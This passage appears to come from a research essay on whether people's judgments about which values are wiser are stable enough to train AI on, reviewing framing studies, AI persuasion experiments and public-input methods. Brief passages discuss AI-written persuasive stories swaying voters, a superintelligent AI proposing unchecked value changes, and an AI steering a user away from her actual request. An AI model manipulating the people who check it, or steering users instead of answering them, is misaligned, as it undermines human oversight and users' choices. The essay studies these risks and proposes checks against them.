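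Reading one story might affect how people judge the other, so researchers should also use separate groups. One group would read only the first story, another only the second, and a third would see the two cards with no story, before everyone says which value is wiser. If 80 percent chose curiosity after the first story and 40 percent after the second, the direction of the story would have moved the result by 40 points. The group without a story would provide the baseline. Researchers need about 95 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 60 and 40 percent, so the trial's 500 participants would have been more than enough to test one pair of values.

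The two stories should be equally long, vivid and well written, but researchers shouldn't adjust them to be equally convincing. If curiosity really is wiser, an honest story about moving to discipline should convince fewer people than one about moving to curiosity, and the test is meant to detect that difference. Taylor's argument about changes that only go one way predicts it.

A persuasive story could also make the graph look stable when the judgments behind it are not. Suppose people would be evenly divided without a story, and a story raises each voter's chance of endorsing the move it describes to 70 percent. A majority of 15 voters would then endorse the move 95 percent of the time. If GPT-4 had written the opposite story, a majority would have endorsed the opposite move just as reliably. Because a retest with the same story would sway voters in the same direction, the majority's answer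 would be the same about 90 percent of the time, even if each voter had a 42 percent chance of changing her vote.

### Wording and order in moral verdicts

No study found so far has tested wisdom judgments with reversed stories. Much more research has examined whether the way a particular case is presented changes people's moral verdicts on it, but those verdicts are closer to first-order preferences than wisdom judgments are.

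The best-known example is a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the results as lives saved, 72 percent of people favoured the certain programme, but only 22 percent did when the same results were described as deaths.

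Most effects of this kind are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral options. In experiments that gave the two descriptions to different people, the average gap was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With a gap of 0.22, a randomly chosen person who read the wording that favoured an option would rate it higher than a randomly chosen person who read the other wording about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if wording had no effect.

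Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing effect by giving both versions to the same people, because a difference between groups can hide individual changes in opposite directions. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, but not all.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments on irrelevant influences, concludes that the order in which cases are presented probably affects verdicts, mainly on borderline cases. It finds little good evidence that disgust or cleanliness affects them. If wisdom judgments behave the same way, presentation should hardly affect the verdict that thinking critically about viewpoints is wiser than just listing them, but it could matter much more for verdicts about growth and adherence.

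The order in which people read moral dilemmas can change their judgments, and philosophers were about as susceptible to this as other people with graduate degrees in one study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in the draft of their 2015 paper *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, somebody saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person, and in another, somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of it. Among those who read about the sidetrack first, 24 percent gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45 percent of those who read about the push first.

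The researchers also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. The effect was also just as large among philosophers who said they'd had a stable opinion on the issue before the study. A longer discussion might do more than a minute of extra thought. Still, these results are a reason not to rely on an instruction to reflect, or on voters' own reports that their views are settled.

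Landy and colleagues found that people's ratings of actions can reverse when they compare the actions instead of rating each one singly. In one such reversal, participants considered killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save only a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they rated each action on its own, but the indirect killing as worse when they saw the two together. The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks. One plausible explanation is that people find it hard to judge how much a number of lives should count without another number to compare it with, whereas the directness of a killing is striking on its own.

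Participants in the moral graph trial did both kinds of task, first picking wise values from six cards and then comparing values in pairs. A value might do well in the first task and badly in the second, which would mean that people's verdicts depend on how researchers ask for them. The comparison could still be right, since seeing two values together can reveal what one of them leaves out. As a first check, researchers could use the trial's data to see whether the cards that people picked more often also tended to win the comparisons.

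### Judgments about what counts

Some philosophers have made a prediction similar to the claim about wisdom. Philip Stratton-Lake suggests that order and wording may affect people's verdicts on whether to kill one person to save five, but should hardly affect their judgment that a death counts against an action. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested this in a series of experiments in Britain.

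In one of them, 98 people read a version of the disease problem. Half read about people being saved and the other half about people dying. They all said which programme they favoured and then, whichever it was, whether they agreed with four statements about what counted for or against each programme.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the certain programme | 66% | 20% |
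| Agreed that the 200 survivors count for it | 87% | 90% |
| Agreed that the 400 deaths count against it | 74% | 92% |
| Agreed that the chance of saving everyone counts for the risky programme | 94% | 84% |
| Agreed that the risk of saving nobody counts against it | 91% | 84% |

Changing the wording moved the preference by 46 points and agreement about the 400 deaths by 18 points. The differences for the other three statements were small enough to be due to chance. This is some of the most favourable evidence for the claim, because the same people gave both kinds of answer under the same change of wording.

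Part of the contrast arises because nearly everyone agrees that deaths count against a programme, which left the judgments little room to move. Measuring both effects in standard deviations reduces this problem. On that measure, the preference moved by about 1.1 standard deviations, the judgment about the 400 deaths by about 0.7, and the other three judgments by less than 0.25. The judgments about what counts still look steadier than the preference, but wording clearly affected the one about the 400 deaths.

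Andow found no sign that it mattered whether the person facing the choice was a stranger called Abigail or the participant, which is mildly reassuring for a method that asks people to judge fictional characters. The order of the cases did have some effect. In the last experiment, which had 300 participants, 93 percent of those who first read about diverting a runaway trolley agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley. Among those who had just read about pushing a man off a bridge, only 75 percent agreed. Up to a quarter of participants gave inconsistent answers about the same consideration in two cases. Andow concludes that framing effects on such judgments are mostly minor.

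Some of the inconsistency may come from participants misreading the question. A participant asked whether a death "counts against" an action may think the question is whether the action is wrong. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reran two of the experiments with safeguards against such misreadings. Agreement rose to about 90 percent, roughly the share of participants who correctly worked out which of three people was the shortest. Questions about wisdom need similar safeguards, because "wiser" is easier to misread than "counts against".

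Judging that a consideration is relevant is also easier than judging which of two values is wiser. In the disease problem, people mostly agreed under both wordings about which considerations were relevant, but they favoured different programmes depending on the wording. The wording may have changed how much weight they gave each consideration.

Evidence about general principles is mixed. The first of two studies in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reported that the order in which philosophers read particular cases affected which general principles they later endorsed. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In one order, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it, compared with 46 percent in the other. They may have adjusted their view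 of the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

This result did not reappear in the second study, where 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 62 percent after the other. Yet the order still strongly affected whether participants rated the two actions the same. Support for the doctrine seemed steadier than the verdicts, but the order had less opportunity to influence it because everyone had read both cases before being asked about the doctrine.

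Which cases people read mattered more than the order they read them in. Some participants read about somebody pushing a hiker, and others read about a man falling through a trapdoor. This difference shouldn't affect anyone's view of the doctrine of double effect, since both victims die as a means of saving others. But among people without a philosophy degree, 60 percent of those who read about the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 percent of those who read about the trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that people use the doctrine to explain why pushing someone feels worse, although the doctrine isn't about pushing. The trial's stories could have a similar effect. A voter might dislike the exhausted narrator's routines and conclude that discipline is the less wise value.

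### Defending the opposite answer

A person may not notice that somebody has reversed her judgment. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with 160 people they approached in a Swedish park. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email.

The researchers had put the original wording of some statements on a slip lightly glued to the page. When a participant turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to her original ratings. She then read aloud and explained three of her answers, two of which now said the opposite of what she had meant.

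Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

People accepted reversals of general principles about as often as reversals of concrete issues (about 56 and 50 percent, a difference that could be due to chance). One principle is especially relevant because it compares two values: protecting citizens' personal integrity, roughly their privacy, is more important for a society than promoting their welfare. The reversed version puts welfare first. Hall and colleagues found no difference between the individual principles, so people seem to have accepted this reversal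 about as readily as the others. "More important" isn't the same as "wiser", and the principle isn't about a particular situation, but few experiments come this close to reversing a judgment about two values.

Accepting a reversed answer is different from changing one's mind. The participants had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in, and some may have assumed they had misread a complicated sentence. The researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows what the participants would have answered a week later. The experiment does show that people can give sincere reasons for a view they didn't originally express, so a good explanation for a changed verdict doesn't prove that the person reasoned their way to it.

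The same caution applies to the 95 percent of people in the trial who felt well represented by the merged cards that replaced their own. The cards may have fitted, but people might also accept a poor match when a researcher presents it as theirs. As a simple control, researchers could give some participants a card that GPT-4 had judged different from their own and count how many objected.

### Persuasion by AI

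The trial took place in 2023, and newer AI systems may well write more persuasive stories than GPT-4 did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

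Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points relative to a chat about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points. Of the people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

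When 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation can therefore move first-order preferences a long way, but most of the change doesn't last. Nobody asked these participants which of two values was wiser, so the results can't show whether such judgments would move less or recover more slowly.

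A retest could mislead if the effect of a story fades like that of a conversation. Many voters would then have drifted back towards their original view after several months, but showing them the same story again could renew the effect, and their votes would appear never to have changed. Half of the participants in a retest should therefore see the cards without the story.

It is less clear how persuasive a short story is. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage largely to the amount of information they provided, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A version that had to write as briefly and slowly as a human made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. Human persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, and these conversations were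 no more persuasive than the rest. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a clean test of storytelling, but it gives no sign that stories are especially persuasive.

On the other hand, a voter judging a policy may already know something about it, and she can object during the conversation. Everything she knows about a fictional narrator comes from GPT-4, including the happy ending. A story might therefore change her judgment of its narrator quite easily.

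Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to a moral graph, and that humans could check its additions. They see the votes on stories as evidence that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom. To do this well, people would have to reject well-told stories about bad moves. A related result from the persuasion experiments is discouraging: how strongly participants suspected their partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People who miss false facts might still recognise a bad value. Researchers could test this with a move that people reject when they see only the cards, such as from honest advice to flattery. They could ask a current model to write the best story it can about that move, then count how many readers say that the narrator became wiser.

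## What follows for guiding AI by public input

Developers who use RLHF rarely ask the same person to rate the same reply twice. They train the model on the first rating, which then affects its replies in many conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these ratings never expressed a preference. They distinguish four types of rater response and recommend a different treatment for each.

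| Type of response | Example from one rater | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Scored the same neutral reply about Kanye West at 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact, which comes from a faulty task or careless reading | Scored at 47 and at 1 a reply that merely repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen the raters |
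| Genuine preference, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Scored at 63 and at 85 a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it |

In one collection of ratings, researchers found 44 cases where someone gave the same reply clearly different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and only 1 as a genuine preference. These cases were all inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

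In another dataset they analyzed, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. They report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. This is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds, because nobody rated the same request twice. Raters counted as inconsistent if their scores for requests on one theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot compared with their scores in general. Someone who rated a worried parent's question about self-harm very differently from a request for instructions could therefore be counted as inconsistent.

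The percentage is also hard to reconstruct. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts flipped when all five came from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. Together, these counts match the 18.6 percent if there were 150 requests. In that case, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11 percent of verdicts.

Even so, the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so keeping only their answers would have made the training data stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on filtered answers would be better.

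Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that asking about principles may not solve the problem. Most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy", but some may never have considered what that would require. Agreement could also depend on whether the principle is worded as "AI should be honest" or "AI should not deceive users". They offer no data on this and rely on Converse, whose repeated questions were about policies. The two sentences about honesty also don't mean quite the same thing, since an AI can leave out an awkward fact without deceiving anyone.

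The warning is still plausible, and it applies to values cards too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for the problem by making people choose between principles and seeing whether their choices predict their judgments of particular cases. Judging one value wiser than another is closer to such a choice than simply endorsing a value, although a voter can say yes to a pleasant story without having to give anything up.

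### The argument for anchoring AI in wisdom judgments

Klingefjord and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues want to base AI on something more durable than ratings. Their reasons amount to an argument with four premises about judgments of which values are wiser:

1. They last longer than preferences.
2. They are harder to manipulate.
3. They can guide an AI in cases that nobody was asked about.
4. People would accept an AI that follows them.

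If all four are true, developers have a good reason to train on these judgments, but each could be false while the others hold.

Nobody has yet asked the same people twice for both their preferences and their judgments about which values are wiser, to test whether the judgments last longer. How long the judgments need to last depends on how often the developer consults the public. A company that replaces its model every year and consults the public for each new one needs judgments that hold for about a year, while a company that consults the public once and keeps reusing the results needs them to hold for much longer. Stable answers would also make training easier, since models in the kidney studies predicted unstable answers less well.

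Klingefjord and colleagues argue that manipulation is less likely to work on values cards because people learn what to attend to by living by a value. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat a slogan, but it probably won't help them produce a detailed and convincing card. This argument is reasonable for the cards, but it doesn't apply to the votes on which value is wiser, because people can vote without having lived by either value.

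A small group could also change the graph. If an arrow has ten votes for it and five against, five more opponents would remove it by creating a tie. The software picks stories close to each participant's own card, so an organised group could submit similar cards and be fairly confident of voting on the same arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues deal only with well-meaning participants and leave determined manipulators for later work. RLHF is also open to manipulation because someone could bribe its raters, so neither method has a proven advantage here. Persuasive AI makes manipulation a more urgent problem for both.

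To train a model on a moral graph, developers would have software identify the context of a conversation, such as "when advising someone in distress". They would then look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and human or AI raters would score possible replies by how well they follow that value's card. Developers would repeat these steps at every turn because the context can change during the conversation.

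One of the researchers tried the lookup with GPT-4 in a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take prescribed Ritalin. None of the trial's three questions was about medication, but the cards still gave GPT-4 specific things to attend to. The researchers contrast this with a conversation in which Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, chose from a list of publicly drafted principles and gave more generic advice. They report no ratings of either conversation, so the comparison is only a demonstration.

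A better test would build a graph from two scenarios and compare how well it and a model trained on preferences predict people's verdicts in a third. Even a graph that passed might mislead an AI because, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, participants described values from their own lives, and the ideal role of an AI in therapy may differ from a human therapist's.

The trial's participants mostly approved of the process and the graph, but nobody asked them about the behaviour of a model trained on it. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022), a survey of about 1,000 US workers, provides the best evidence that people would accept being overruled. Respondents disagreed sharply about abortion, and many said they would keep their view even if they changed their minds about whether a fetus is conscious. Yet they generally favoured letting society decide policy by some form of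 reflection, such as democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts or long thought. On average, they still favoured this when told to assume that the process had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion.

People whose value loses in a moral graph are similarly asked to accept the result. But these participants judged imaginary procedures, and most expected results somewhat closer to their own views than current policy is. In a second survey designed to challenge the finding, support weakened when the people deciding held moral or political beliefs opposite to the participant's. Any real moral graph will include some voters with such beliefs.

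People may also accept public input into how an AI behaves without wanting the AI to make important decisions. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but the result gives no reason to assume that most people would hand political decisions to AI.

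### An AI that adds its own arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend a moral graph. It would propose a new value, draw an arrow to it from an existing one, and explain what the new value clarifies or balances. People would check the arrow, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems that they could also check.

Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the moral graph with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. People might have no way to inspect the AI's reasoning, whereas they could examine each step in a moral graph and reject it.

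In the trial, GPT-4 chose the pairs of values and wrote the stories, but the values came from the participants. If an AI invented a value, nobody would have lived by it yet, so voters couldn't compare the story with anyone's experience. They would have to judge the move to that value by its explanation alone.

The proposal needs verdicts that hold up when people are challenged or the question is reframed. Giving the same verdict twice isn't enough, because a person who approves of every well-told story would have a switch rate of zero and still approve every bad arrow. For each new arrow, checkers should read the AI's case for the move and the best case against it, ideally from a system with no stake in the result. Researchers should also slip in moves they know to be bad, to measure how many the checkers catch.

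A single mistaken arrow could change which value wins. In the earlier example with invented votes, "thinking critically" won with 2.57 points. If an AI wrongly added an arrow from it to a new value, the new value would receive 1 + 0.85 × 2.57, or about 3.2 points, and become the winner.

Mistakes also accumulate along a chain of arrows. If 95 percent of the arrows people approve would survive strong objections, and errors are independent, a chain of 20 arrows would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no bad ones. At 99 percent per arrow, the chance would be 82 percent.

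People should therefore also compare the newest value directly with one from much earlier in the chain. If they approve of every step but reject the overall change, developers shouldn't use the new value. This check gets harder as the AI encounters less familiar situations, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a moral graph may work poorly in contexts where no human has become wise.

### Objections and replies

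A stable judgment can still be a prejudice. Suppose that, every year, most people in a community judge obedience a wiser value than curiosity when advising girls, but not when advising boys. Someone who defends using these judgments can reply that a wiser value, by definition, has to clarify or balance what the other value was about, and that nobody could explain why obedience does this only for girls. But voters don't have to explain their judgments. Discussion with the girls themselves would be a better safeguard, as would asking voters to judge the same case with the sexes swapped.

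Developers could make the problem worse by giving more weight to people who never change their answers. In the harm ratings, consistent raters differed from the others in how strict they were, so giving them more weight could change how strict the overall result is. It seems safer to count every voter equally and require a minimum level of stability before using a result.

Another objection is that an AI with a fixed target would stop people from learning. Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery to criticise models based on preferences. Such a model can record that people's preferences changed but not that the change was an improvement. A record of which values people judged wiser in 1800 would have been no better than a preference model if nobody had updated it. Edelman and colleagues want AI to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by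 pressure or manipulation. A moral graph can represent a change that people would endorse as a new arrow, but only if developers keep asking people which values they judge wiser.

The AI may also influence the public's answers. If a widely used chatbot favours curiosity over discipline for ten years, many of the next voters will have grown up with its advice. Their agreement with the original verdict would look like evidence that the verdict was stable, even though the chatbot had helped to produce that agreement. Researchers could look for this influence by comparing frequent users with people who rarely use chatbots, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

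People may also reasonably want an AI to respect what they prefer now. A user who wants a short answer shouldn't have to discuss her deeper values first. This applies to serious matters too. If the Christian girl asked what her church teaches about abortion, an AI that steered her towards personal growth instead of answering would be treating her request as a mistake.

Developers can reasonably use judgments about which values are wiser to set an AI's defaults, and let users ask for something else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by people in 75 countries. The writers often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if asked. People can't express that distinction by choosing the better of two replies or by voting on which value is wiser, so developers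 would have to ask separately which defaults a user may override.

### Other ways to use public input

Developers can also collect the reasons behind people's preferences. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase the concern in English, and the other politely asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the second. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that the annotator liked longer, more complete answers, but the annotator wrote that the first reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

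Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such explanations into general principles. They grouped similar principles, summarised each group, and kept the summaries that best predicted people's choices. They added principles from people's general statements about AI, because people explaining a choice between replies seldom mention dangers that current models already avoid. People preferred the resulting list to one inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two lists scored about the same on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the preferred list emphasised ethics and safety more.

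Reasons could also help with stability, since a person might change her choice but keep her reason. For example, she might still want the chatbot not to be dismissive but change her mind about which reply is less dismissive. Bell and colleagues didn't ask anyone twice, so we don't know how often this happens. Their method is also somewhat noisy, because it selects principles by how well they predict choices that people might not repeat.

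A publicly drafted constitution is a list of principles for an AI to follow, made by asking people about the principles directly. Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a process called Collective Constitutional AI and used it to make what was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on input collected from the public. Participants proposed statements and voted on them using the online platform Polis. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the results as vague, citing statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People could endorse the second statement all their lives, and it would still give an AI no guidance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a similar problem with truthfulness, which 49 percent of people asked for. Some meant that the AI should cite sources, some that it should rely on experts, and some that it should share unpopular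 views.

Companies still write the most influential documents for guiding AI themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a document that directly shapes how the company's model behaves. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company doesn't claim its constitution flows "from the governed". Microsoft published its code of conduct for AI in September 2026.

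OpenAI has gone further in consulting the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. A separate model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response to the disagreements and rejected or postponed others.

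These rankings are first-order preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that its method doesn't show how people weigh principles against each other or how their views change over time. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI could have gone back to them with the proposals to check this, and repeated a few of the original rankings at the same time to measure stability with little extra effort. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The company revises it as it learns from use and feedback, so later rounds of public input could inform it.

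Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes reviewing AI constitutions on a fixed schedule. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace them. Because each council would have different members, a different choice wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind. To test that, some former members would have to answer the questions again.

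### What to do in each of four cases

Before training, a developer can repeat some questions to check whether people's answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. But they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, and voters in the moral graph trial judged only three stories each, so it would make more sense in a trial like that to measure the consistency of the group than of each voter. If a quarter of the 500 participants had voted again on their three stories two weeks later, the 375 repeated votes would have been enough to estimate how often votes changed overall, to within about four percentage points. But there would have been fewer than four repeated votes per arrow in the graph, too few to show which arrows were unreliable.

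How often a developer should ask again depends on how many changes last. Suppose people switch 15 percent of their answers in a month, and a third round shows that a fifth of those switches last. Then 3 percent of answers change for good each month, and at that rate about 9 percent will be out of date after three months and 31 percent after a year. At half a percent a month, about 11 percent would be out of date after two years, so a two-year schedule like Frazier's would be reasonable. If nearly all the switches are noise, asking more often won't make the results more current, and the developer should instead ask more people or ask each person several times.

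Preferences and judgments about which values are wiser may each prove stable or unstable, and the result may differ by topic. The intervals below are starting points that a developer should adjust to the measured rate of lasting change.

| What proves stable | What to train on | When to ask again | What to leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Wisdom judgments for defaults, preferences for style and permitted exceptions | Every two years, or after a major event | Cases where the two conflict |
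| Only wisdom judgments | Wisdom judgments for defaults | Wisdom judgments every two years, preferences in each conversation | Anything a user can safely choose on the spot |
| Only preferences | Preferences, together with people's reasons for them | Preferences every year, wisdom judgments once the question has improved | Which value should guide contested advice |
| Neither | Only the points on which people do give steady answers | After information and discussion, then again some months later | The contested answer itself |

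A person's preferences and judgments about which values are wiser can conflict even if both are stable. Year after year, a devout participant might say that growth is the wiser guide for answering the Christian girl considering an abortion, yet want the chatbot to advise her against it. Developers shouldn't assume that the judgment about wisdom takes priority. They can show participants the conflict and ask which should guide the AI. Until they know, the AI can ask the girl what kind of help she wants.

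The case for basing AI on wisdom judgments is strongest if those judgments are stable while preferences aren't, and if the judgments also hold up after discussion and when the stories are reversed. Ratings of individual replies would then be poor training data for contested topics, but the AI should still respect users' requests. Someone who wants bullet points today and a conversation tomorrow isn't making a mistake, and the AI can follow each request.

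If preferences are stable but judgments about which values are wiser are not, a moral graph would add noise and expense. Developers should then train on preferences, but look at people's reasons for them, since a preference that comes from habit or addiction can be stable too. They should also find out why the judgments changed. If people gave good reasons for the changes and kept their new judgments, they may still have been learning, and a later round could produce a more useful graph.

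When neither people's preferences nor their judgments about which values are wiser are stable, the majority view on the day of a survey is a weak basis for training an AI. The AI could instead explain the main considerations and help users think them through without favouring an answer. Some decisions can't wait for public opinion to settle, such as whether to help someone disable a reactor's safety systems. For those, a company or legislature should set the rule, give its reasons publicly and take responsibility for it.
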